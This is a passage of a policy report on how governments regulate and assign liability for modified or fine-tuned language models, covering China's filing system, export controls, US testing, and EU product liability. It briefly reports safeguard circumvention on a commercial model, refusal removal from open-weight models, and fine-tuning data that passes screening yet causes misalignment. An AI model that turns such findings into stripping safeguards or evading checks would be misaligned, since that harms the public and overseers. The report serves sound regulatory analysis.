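This shows that a government can set a pass mark for language models and apply it to hundreds of services. But the test mainly covers what a chatbot tells the public, and its pass marks would be less suited to catastrophic risks. A model passes the refusal test even if it answers 15 of the 300 questions it should have refused. That many failures may be tolerable if the answers are rude remarks about officials, but not if they are instructions for making a pathogen.

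By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the filing, 446 of them during that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina, reports that the total had reached 988 by 30 June 2026. The authorities publish the names of services that passed but not of those that failed, so outsiders can't calculate the refusal rate. In Beijing, the process took two months on average in February 2026, after officials began offering companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

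### A fine-tuned model needs its own Chinese filing

China treats modified models far more strictly than the EU or California. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's filed model needs a full filing of its own, while a company that only builds an app on the model normally just has to register the app. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* says that to qualify for registration, the app must call the filed model directly through an authorised connection, the model's provider must cooperate, and the company must not train, fine-tune, merge or materially alter the model. Local offices handle these registrations and had registered 598 apps and functions by the end of June 2026.

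The full filing requirement applies to a modification however little compute it uses. A company that spends an hour training a small adapter needs a full filing, while under the one-third rule it could spend months training the same model without becoming a provider. AppInChina adds that a company needs a full filing if it deploys a model independently, even without changing it. Requiring a filing in that case is reasonable for safety, because a company running its own copy can remove the filters that officials tested.

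Modified models make up much of the Chinese register. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* counts 92 filed models in the city that companies developed independently and 109 that they fine-tuned from models already on the register. So it's possible to assess fine-tuned models one by one, at least a few hundred a year. A live service must display the name of its model and its filing or registration number, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. These details make it easier to find the affected services when a widely used model has a fault.

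The number of filings in China stays manageable because the rules cover only public services. A company that fine-tunes a model for its own staff doesn't normally need to file, and the rules don't require a safety check before a developer uploads weights for others to download. Successful filings for applications averaged little more than one a day in the first half of 2026, compared with thousands of daily uploads to Hugging Face. China's filing system is therefore good evidence about approving chatbots, but it doesn't cover the release of weights, which is the strongest reason to require approval because it can't be reversed.

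### Permission to send a model abroad

An October 2026 proposal comes closer to that step, though for different reasons. China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies jointly with the science ministry and invited comments until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, a company has to register before it transfers a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or passes control of it to a foreign owner.

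荣智慧 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the magazine 南风窗, gives the proposed thresholds for large models. The core technology of a model would be restricted if any one of these is true:

- Its training took at least 10^26 FLOP.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 exceed the parameter limit. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so it would qualify only through its ranking.

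The restriction would apply when a company installs such a model on computers abroad. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* that, according to the ministry, foreign customers could still use restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and could run lightweight versions on their own devices. A company that installs a model on its own cloud servers abroad could get an automatic licence.

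Technology that is already public would be exempt, so the controls would hardly affect DeepSeek's V4 Pro or the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so it would not be exempt. Publishing a restricted model for the first time would also qualify for an automatic licence, under which the ministry says an export can leave almost as soon as the exporter reports it. This would effectively only require developers to notify the government before an irreversible release, which could still be useful but would give officials no occasion to test the model.

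The rules are less clear about a private modification of a public model. Suppose a Chinese company fine-tunes Kimi K3 on confidential data and wants to install the result at a customer's site in Brazil. Only the original weights are public, and the modified model still has over 2 trillion parameters. The company might need a licence for the whole model, only for what it added, or not at all. The final list should settle this, since adapting open models for foreign customers is an obvious business for Chinese firms.

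The controls are also a limited guide to safety approval because safety is only part of their purpose. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), one of the ministry's aims is to prevent misuse, such as AI systems writing and altering malicious software. But the draft also covers solar panels and is part of a wider effort to keep valuable technology in China, so a safe model could still need a licence.

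### India's permission rule lasted two weeks

On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to Indian users, and to label such models as fallible. Start-ups protested, and three days later the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that the advisory was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry issued a new version that kept the labelling requirement but dropped the need for permission.

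The ministry had not said what tests a model needed, how long an application would take or what would make officials refuse it. It was also unclear whether an advisory could be legally binding. Read literally, the rule would have covered almost every modified model, because most companies and people who modify a model test it much less than the original developer did. India's experience is weak evidence against requiring approval in general, since Carpenter and Ezell wouldn't count this as approval regulation. But it does suggest that a government should decide on its tests before announcing that companies must pass them.

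### Approval in stages in Utah

Utah is trying a much narrower approach. In a pilot that began in October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

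The stages let the state learn from real patients while a doctor can still stop a mistake. How much it learns depends on how rare the mistakes are. If a fraction r of decisions contain a serious error, and the physician recognises every one, the chance of seeing no errors among n patients is

(1 − r)^n

With an error rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no errors is 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 after 100 patients and 0.99^500 ≈ 0.007 after 500. The first stage would miss the problem more than a third of the time, but the first two together would almost certainly reveal it. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of seeing no errors after 500 patients is still 61%. This is good enough for acne creams, but not for drugs that can kill or for a general chatbot whose worst failures may happen once in a million conversations.

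Utah has approved a use rather than a model, which makes modified models easier to handle because the state can judge prescriptions without deciding whether the model behind them is legally new. But the record from the first 500 patients applies only to the version that treated them. If Nolla Health later replaced or retrained the model, the safest course would be to repeat the first stage, which might take a busy service only a few days.

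### The United States tests first and argues about licences

In 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal published a framework under which companies developing advanced general-purpose models would need a licence from an independent body. Their more cautious Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over information on request. Anyone who deployed such a system without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. Under the bill as introduced, developers would not have to pass the tests before deployment, but the department would have to propose a permanent system, which could include licensing.

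Like SB 53's, the bill's compute threshold raises the question of whether it also applies to a start-up that cheaply adapts a covered model. If lawmakers excluded adapted models, someone modifying a model could remove the developer's safeguards the day after they passed federal testing.

President Trump's administration chose voluntary testing. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis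 by the lobbying firm BGR. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the order expressly does not create mandatory licensing or clearance.

Ten days after the president signed it, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic. The company had just released Fable 5, which HSF Kramer describes as essentially its restricted model Mythos with added safeguards for public use. After reports that people could get around those safeguards, the department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Two weeks later the department exempted certain trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5.

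For a while, selected organisations could use the more dangerous version while the public couldn't use the safer one. This had some logic, because the department was in effect approving users, and a bank or power company that the government has vetted is less likely to misuse a model than an anonymous customer is. The stop was temporary, and by November Anthropic was selling a newer public version, Fable 5.2. But the episode shows why approving a model together with its safeguards is risky. If the safeguards fail, the public has the underlying model, so a regulator should also test the model without them.

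The legal basis was disputed. Mayer Brown notes that the department had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote access to software was not an export. An Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the authority plausible but the facts unclear. Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the government over military use of its models. There is no evidence that this influenced the order, but a company in that position would trust a published test more than a letter giving it 90 minutes to respond.

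The voluntary system isn't very open either. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the government finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it by September. Outsiders therefore can't tell when a retrained version has to be tested again. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, check the assessments. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the civilian testing centre, a supposedly independent division of the Commerce Department, had been told to report informally to a White House office.

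The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 goes much further. It would ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, wrote that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

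The ban is unusual in covering a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level abilities across a broad range of tasks, according to the sponsors' summary (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). An original developer would have to consider what others could turn its model into, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. That is the right question to ask before releasing weights, but with prison as a possible penalty, the law needs to define "easily", for example by specifying the modifier's budget and a list of techniques. Better training methods would also make more models easy to modify each year, so an unchanged model could become illegal.

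### Approving companies instead of models

In early December 2026, the administration and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) agreed on dates for commitments on how the companies are run. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. These commitments are far from licensing, but they focus on the company instead of each model.

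If a regulator has approved a company's way of testing and releasing models, the company can release retrained versions every week without a new application. European aviation works partly like this, in that a design company with the right approval can classify its own changes to an aircraft and approve the minor ones. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that AI rules should apply to companies that spend heavily on AI research, partly because thresholds for individual models go out of date. Their proposal is about which companies to regulate, and a government could use their spending test without requiring licences.

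In 2017, the FDA began a pre-certification pilot for approving companies that make medical software. It worked with nine companies, including Apple and Roche, to test whether a developer with a good record could face a lighter review of its products. In 2022, the agency concluded that it would need new powers from Congress to run such a scheme properly.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of relying on a trusted company. Boeing modified a design that regulators first certified in 1967 and added software that could push the nose down. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. After two crashes killed 346 people, a House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software and that the regulator had failed to supervise the company adequately. A language model's developer would also know far more about its updates than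 the regulator, so a regulator that approved companies rather than each model would still need to test individual models without warning.

The table shows what each kind of approval would do in three common cases.

| Case | Approving each model | Approving each use | Approving the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist uploads a copy that refuses nothing | Illegal without approval, but the hobbyist is unlikely to apply | No effect until someone puts the copy to a regulated use | No effect, unless the law bans unlicensed people from modifying models |
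| A hospital fine-tunes a model to recommend drug doses | A new application, probably to a regulator who knows little about dosing | A medical regulator tests the recommendations | The hospital needs a licence, or has to hire a company that has one |
| A large developer retrains its own chatbot every month | Twelve applications a year | Only regulated uses, such as medical advice, need a check | The developer follows its approved procedure |

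Approving uses works best for the hospital, because a regulator can define a good answer and identify the responsible organisation. Approving the company suits the developer's monthly updates, provided that someone outside the company tests a few of them. In practice, the hobbyist escapes all three kinds of approval, which is a reason to focus on the release that makes the hobbyist's copy possible.

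Government approval of an individual model is easiest to justify as a one-time requirement, before the weights of an exceptionally capable model first become public. The regulator could test the most dangerous version that someone with ample funding could plausibly make, and approve ordinary modifications in advance. Anyone who later gave the model a dangerous ability that the regulator hadn't tested for would need a new approval. Regulators don't yet have the test this would require, and a government that started now would have to treat its first few decisions as experiments.

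## Who should carry the duties and the liability?

Every duty discussed so far, from sending a notice to applying for approval, could fall on the original developer, the modifier, the deployer or the platform that hosts the model. If a modified model hurts someone anyway, a court has to decide which of them pays. A common principle in accident law, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out in 1970, is to put the cost on whoever could have avoided the accident most cheaply. This principle gives no single answer for language models, because the original developer knows most about the model, while the modifier knows most about the change and how people will use the result.

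### Three ways to divide responsibility

Governments could directly regulate those who modify models, or they could make the original developers guard against what others do to their models. They could also rely on liability law and voluntary guidance instead of passing new rules. Williams and colleagues compare these options and think a combination may work best.

The best reason to regulate modifiers is that a regulator can then act against the party that made the model dangerous. If the law covers only original developers, a company that removes a model's safeguards may have breached only a licence. The main drawback is that there are many modifiers, and some couldn't comply. A start-up that uses a fine-tuning service can't inspect the weights or the original training data, so it may not understand why a test result changed. A law could also require modifiers to write safety cases, which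 are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Williams and colleagues worry that the quality of safety cases would then fall, because there are too few experts to write them and too few officials to read them.

Putting the duties on original developers keeps the law narrow and builds on work that several large companies already do. But no developer can foresee every modification, and a cautious one may respond by forbidding harmless changes or storing customers' conversations for long periods. A company barred from training on a certain kind of data could also evade the law by setting up a subsidiary to do the training as a "modifier". Lawmakers could prevent this by making whoever has economic control of the work responsible for it.

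Liability law doesn't require anyone to predict which modifications will be dangerous, and companies pay only for harm that has happened. However, victims often can't find out what went wrong inside a model, and courts develop new doctrines slowly. Guidance is the quickest option, but the companies most likely to follow it would probably have been careful anyway.

Williams and colleagues would impose duties on modifiers last, after issuing guidance and setting rules for original developers. Under their suggested guidance, companies would modify only models whose developers provide documentation and accept incident reports. A modifier that suspected its version was riskier than the original would assess it before deployment. Courts could use government guidance to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, so the guidance might have legal force even though it is voluntary.

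This order makes sense for open-weight models, which need testing before release. It is less convincing for a company that fine-tunes a very capable model and sells the result to the public. That company can already compare the model's answers before and after fine-tuning at little cost, and there is no good reason to wait for injuries before requiring this comparison.

### Checking customers and their data

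For original developers that run a fine-tuning service, the closest comparison in Williams and colleagues' paper is EU law on explosives precursors, which are ordinary chemicals, such as ammonium nitrate, that people can also use to make bombs. According to the European Parliament's *Marketing and use of explosives precursors* (2019), a summary of the law, members of the public can't buy the restricted chemicals without a licence from their country. Before selling one to a business, the seller must ask for proof of identity, the company's trade and registration details, and the intended use. The seller then judges whether the use fits the trade, and keeps the information for 18 months. It can refuse a sale if it has reasonable doubts, and must report a suspicious one within 24 hours.

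A fine-tuning service could ask its customers the same questions. If a dental clinic wanted to train a model on virology papers, the service could ask why and refuse the job if the answer made no sense. Under the explosives law, sellers also don't have to repeat the check within a year if a customer's orders haven't changed much. A similar exemption would suit a bank that retunes its customer-service model every month.

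A bomb-maker who runs out of ammonium nitrate has to buy more, and a large order may raise suspicion, but someone with a copy of a model's weights never needs to go back to the supplier. A few thousand examples can be enough to change the model's behaviour. Checks on customers therefore work best when the company keeps the weights and sees every training job.

Companies already do some of this. In March 2025, Williams and colleagues cited Anthropic's statements that it monitored use, OpenAI's limits on how much customers could fine-tune, and Google DeepMind's practice of leaving a safety margin in its capability assessments. Later that year, OpenAI offered reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini only to organisations that had verified their identity. It also tested tuned models for 13 categories of harm and blocked those that failed too often in any category. Microsoft checked customers' training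 data for harmful content before fine-tuning and tested the tuned model before allowing deployment. In 2026, OpenAI began closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Whatever the company's reasons, closing the service restricts modification more than any check could.

Data checks catch obviously harmful material, but customers can disguise what they are doing. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Fine-tuning services should therefore test the tuned model as well as its data.

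A limit on the amount of training would do little. Williams and colleagues suggest, as one example, requiring developers to block fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the original compute, or to run extra checks if they allow it. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, this would allow fine-tuning on 1.5 trillion tokens, which is 15,000 times the size of a dataset that most firms would consider large. A ban on certain kinds of data would be more useful.

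Developers can also leave a safety margin. If a developer would be seriously concerned by a model that scores 80 on a test of dangerous biology, and good fine-tuning can add 15 points, it should treat any model that scores above 65 as if it had already reached 80. The developer could also publish the range of modifications it has tested, much as makers of food additives in the United States have to give directions that keep food producers within safe limits. This would help honest modifiers even if the developer couldn't stop dishonest ones.

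The table compares how well these measures work on a fine-tuning service and after a developer has published the weights.

| Measure | On a fine-tuning service | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing likely modifications | The developer can repeat the tests as methods improve | Can prevent a dangerous release only if done beforehand |
| Vetting customers | Keeps out known abusers and some suspicious buyers | One approved person can pass a copy to everyone else |
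| Screening training data | Catches obvious material | Impossible |
| Limiting what customers can change | Easy to enforce | Impossible |
| Safety margin | The developer can adjust it later | Has to allow for years of future methods |
| Licence terms | The company can cut off a customer who breaks them | The company has to find the person and sue |

### Models that resist harmful training

Many of the most popular open-weight models have licences that let people modify them for almost any purpose. DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025, and Alibaba released its Qwen3 models under the Apache licence that April. Meta's licence for Llama does forbid some uses, such as developing weapons. A government could require every developer to include such terms, but someone planning a serious crime is unlikely to obey them.

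Developers could instead try to make models that are difficult to retrain for harmful purposes. Many earlier methods added this resistance late in training, and the models struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of harmful fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from August 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology before pre-training, so that the models never learned the material. They trained several models this way, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This was over ten times as much as models trained with earlier methods could withstand. The filtering did not worsen performance on unrelated tasks, and it added less than 1% to the training compute.

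These are good results for such a cheap measure, but a determined attacker could do far more training. Fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^8) ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP

or about seven hours on one chip, on the European Commission's assumptions. The attacker that OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, with several million dollars' worth of computing, could continue for thousands of times longer if they found enough suitable text.

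O'Brien and colleagues also found that their models could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. Similarly, in OpenAI's worst-case test, web browsing helped a modified version of gpt-oss answer biology questions, even though the company had filtered dangerous biology out of the model's pre-training data. Filtering knowledge also does little to change how a model tends to behave, so it wouldn't prevent the kind of misalignment that training on insecure code can cause. Vaccine researchers may also want some of the knowledge that a filter removes.

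Regulators could reasonably expect developers of the most capable open-weight models to filter their training data, since filtering costs little. They should still require a worst-case test, because the developer can't tell how much protection the filter gives until someone has tried hard to defeat it.

### Sharing the testing

Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance", which divides the testing between the original developer and the company that modifies the model. The developer tests the base model on standard questions and publishes the results. The modifier repeats those tests on the changed model to look for differences, then adds tests for its own intended use. The developer needs to test the base model only once, however many people modify it.

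In one example, a company uses its past decisions to adapt a model that decides who is eligible for car insurance, and the resulting chatbot discriminates against some customers. If the base model discriminates in the same way, the original developer is responsible. If only the modified model does, the fault probably lies in the company's data.

This scheme requires a reliable copy of the original model, which is hard to get if the developer keeps retraining it. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit unmodified models, and a voluntary register where modifiers would record the main features of their modified versions. The EU's existing database covers only high-risk systems and contains descriptions, not models. Hacker and Holweg think storing the models is feasible, since they take up gigabytes or terabytes, but that the training data would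 be too large and sensitive to store.

To encourage developers to register their base models, courts could presume that the fault lay in an unregistered model until its developer showed otherwise, either through documentation or by showing the evidence to a neutral third party in confidence. Lawmakers would have to create this presumption, because courts are unlikely to infer it from a voluntary scheme.

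The repository would be more useful for closed models than for open-weight ones, whose originals are already public, but a central store of closed models would be an obvious target for thieves. It would be safer for each developer to keep its old versions and register a digital fingerprint of each, a short code calculated from the file. If the developer later produced a different version in court, its fingerprint wouldn't match the registered one.

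Hacker and Holweg also want a middle level of duty for modifiers, who now have either all the duties of a model provider or none. After a substantial modification, modifiers would have to assess the new risks before release, in a way proportionate to the change. After a minor one, they would only have to consider the consequences and keep a record. Small companies could use templates, but would be just as liable as large ones.

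### What hosting platforms could do

Most people get modified open-weight models from a hosting platform, and there are far fewer platforms than modifiers. Hacker and Holweg would give these platforms duties similar to those in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Platforms might have to moderate some content, publish reports on what they remove, and let people flag dangerous models. The explosives law goes further by requiring online marketplaces to report suspicious transactions.

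Hugging Face can't thoroughly test every upload, but it could search names and descriptions for models that uploaders advertise as no longer refusing requests. It could also run a short automatic test on any model that passes a certain number of downloads.

A duty on one platform may move the models elsewhere. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models made to depict real people. The technology news site 404 Media reported in July that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. A law would have to cover all the large platforms to prevent such a move. Some models would still move to obscure sites, but fewer people would find them there.

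Platforms that face fines may also remove too much. Some people turn off a model's refusals for safety research, or because it refuses harmless questions about medicine or crime fiction. A reasonable duty would be to act on specific complaints and look more closely at popular versions of the most capable models.

### When a modifier becomes the manufacturer

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires the manufacturer of a defective product to compensate people the product injures, even if the manufacturer was careful. The directive expressly includes software, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 added products launched on 9 December itself, which neither the old rules nor the new ones had covered.

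EU countries have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Germany's parliament scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the law that week (press release, 2026, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). The German rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive normally doesn't bind private companies until a country has implemented it, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the old law for a while.

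The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial losses. Someone falsely accused of a crime in a model's output would have to sue under national law instead. Hacker and Holweg point to a 2013 German judgment, which held that Google had to act once it knew about defamatory suggestions in its search box. They expect courts to treat companies that build or modify language models the same way.

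Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product safety law. Hacker and Holweg argue that the relevant law is the AI Act, so a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model would also become its manufacturer. But if courts used the Commission's one-third rule, hardly any modifier would become a manufacturer in this way.

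A court might instead decide that the AI Act sets no threshold for most models, since the one-third figure appears only in non-binding guidelines. The directive's own test would then apply, under which a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and if it creates or increases a hazard. The amount of compute is irrelevant to this test, so removing a model's safeguards could count even if it takes little compute. Read literally, though, the test has the odd result that the removal might not be substantial if a careful developer had foreseen it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

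Liability also depends on who controlled the modification. A manufacturer has control if it carries out a change itself or consents to someone else's. A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer on its own service therefore probably remains responsible for the result. For open-weight models, a victim could argue that a licence allowing anyone to change the model amounts to consent. Recital 18 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the text that parliament and governments agreed, suggests otherwise, because a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone else's component just by making it technically possible to connect one. But a licence gives explicit permission, so the courts will have to decide whether it counts as consent.

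Most businesses that modify models will count as manufacturers even without Article 8(2). A firm that sells a chatbot under its own name is the chatbot's manufacturer, and is liable for defects in the components it chose, including the base model. It might prefer to count as a substantial modifier, because a modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part it didn't affect. That would be hard to prove after ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the weights.

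Original developers are also liable if they supplied a defective component, but the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model for research is probably exempt. The exemption is less clear for a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its cloud service.

The directive treats retraining more strictly than the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do. Under recitals 39 and 40, a substantially modified product counts as a new one, even if the modification was a software update. A chatbot launched in November 2026 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update in January 2027.

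### Proving which company caused the harm

Victims normally have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The directive makes this easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The victim doesn't have to explain how the AI works. Hacker and Holweg call this a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof. That is too strong, because the victim must still show a likelihood and the company can rebut the presumption.

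Hacker and Holweg would divide responsibility between the original developer and the modifier by asking the original and modified models the same questions. If the original model doesn't produce the harmful answer in a statistically significant number of cases, the modifier is responsible. If it does, the original developer is responsible. Both may be liable if both contributed to the harm.

Statistical significance is a poor test for this, because it depends on how many times someone runs the models. Suppose the original gives a dangerous answer 3% of the time and the modified version 3.5%. That difference isn't significant after 1,000 runs of each model, but it is after 20,000. A court should look at the size of the difference. If p₀ is the original model's rate, p₁ is the modified model's, and the modification only adds dangerous answers, then

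share of dangerous answers due to the modification = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

This share exceeds half only if the modification more than doubled the rate. Courts that ask whether something "more likely than not" caused an injury could use the result directly.

The companies can also agree by contract who will bear the cost. For example, a modifier might promise to reimburse the original developer for any damages the developer has to pay, which lawyers call an indemnity. Under Article 15, such a contract can't reduce what the companies owe the victim. And an indemnity only protects the developer if the modifier can afford to pay. A developer that pays €5 million in damages won't recover much from a start-up with €50,000 in the bank.

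The directive allows a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product to agree not to reclaim damages from that company. A start-up can then sell a fine-tuned model to a large company without risking bankruptcy over one accident, and the victim can still recover damages from the large company.

### Negligence in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the directive, so victims rely mostly on state law. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the harm. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, B, with the harm it would have prevented, which is the probability P of the harm multiplied by its size L. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

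B < P × L

Suppose that testing a fine-tuned model would cost $20,000 and remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $50 million accident. The expected harm is $50,000, which is more than the cost of the test, so a company that skipped it would be negligent. This comparison is more useful for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, whose probability nobody knows.

An original developer would argue that it isn't responsible for what a stranger did to its model. That defence is weaker if the developer could have foreseen the change. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio judgment that failing to design a product against foreseeable misuse can itself be a defect. Any developer now knows that people will try to remove an open-weight model's refusals. The victim would still have to show that a reasonable developer could have guarded against this, for example by filtering the training data or withholding the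 weights.

American law also has strict product liability, but courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a teenager's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, and against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would make the rules clearer. Under the bill, a deployer that substantially modified an AI system could be liable as its developer.

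### An example: bad advice about a boiler

Suppose a German firm downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on 20,000 customer conversations about home repairs. In January 2027 it starts selling the fine-tuned model as an assistant under its own name. A customer writes that he can smell gas near his boiler, and the assistant tells him to relight it. He does, and the explosion injures him and damages his house.

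The firm used far too little compute to become a model provider under the one-third rule, and its home-repair chatbot is probably not a high-risk system. The firm's main duty under the AI Act was to tell customers that they were talking to AI. But its liability doesn't depend on either classification.

The firm's best defence may be that the customer relied on information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong health advice in a column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The customer would reply that the newspaper only printed a columnist's words, whereas the assistant produced its advice by running software. The customer's argument is better, since the directive's recitals recognise that software can cause damage "through its execution", but no court has yet ruled on it.

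If the assistant is a product, it is probably defective, because people can expect a home-repair assistant not to tell them to light a flame near a gas leak. A notice that it "can make mistakes" would not be enough to make it safe. The customer could ask the court to make the firm disclose its conversation logs and test results. If the firm never compared the model before and after fine-tuning, it would struggle to answer a claim that the fine-tuning was to blame.

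The firm would owe the customer compensation even if the base model caused the problem, because a manufacturer is liable for the components it uses. Comparing the two models matters more for what the firm can reclaim. The table gives three possible results from 1,000 runs of similar questions on each model.

| Dangerous answers from the original | Dangerous answers from the tuned model | Share due to fine-tuning | Who probably bears the cost in the end |
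|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 93% | The firm |
| 30 | 60 | 50% | Both, if the original developer is liable at all |
| 60 | 60 | 0% | The original developer, if it is liable at all |

A European company that builds on a free model should assume that it will pay for the model's faults as well as its own. The original developer might avoid liability by qualifying for the open-source exemption or by showing that the company's own design caused the defect. The company may also struggle to collect from a developer in China or the United States.

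If the accident had happened in Ohio, the customer could have sued for negligence. He would have a strong case if the firm had never tested its assistant on gas leaks, since the test costs almost nothing and the danger is obvious. His case would be weaker if the firm had tested carefully and the assistant had failed only because he phrased his question unusually. Under the European directive, the firm's care would make little difference.

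If a hobbyist had instead fine-tuned the model and uploaded it for free, and the customer had run it on his own computer, the directive would not apply, because the hobbyist wasn't engaged in a commercial activity. The customer could still sue the hobbyist for negligence under German law, but he would first have to find out who the hobbyist was.

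## Can regulators detect and stop unlawful modification?

A regulator looking for the hobbyist who uploaded the home-repair model would have the same trouble as the injured customer. It would have to learn that somebody had modified a model, identify that person and the original model, show that the change broke a rule, and issue an order that has some effect. This is easiest when a company offers the model as a service, harder when somebody shares the weights openly, and close to impossible when somebody runs the model privately.

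### Learning that a modification exists

Most of the rules rely on modifiers to report themselves. A company that becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model in the EU has to notify the European Commission, and a company in China has to file before it launches a chatbot. Visible companies with a reputation to lose mostly report. Someone who has turned a model into a tool for fraud won't, and an honest start-up may not realise it has a duty to.

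Regulators can also hear from insiders and business partners. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three new channels: one for complaints about AI systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, one for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and one for companies that build on a general-purpose model to report the model's provider. None is designed for an original developer who discovers a dangerous copy of its own model, although that developer may be the first to recognise it.

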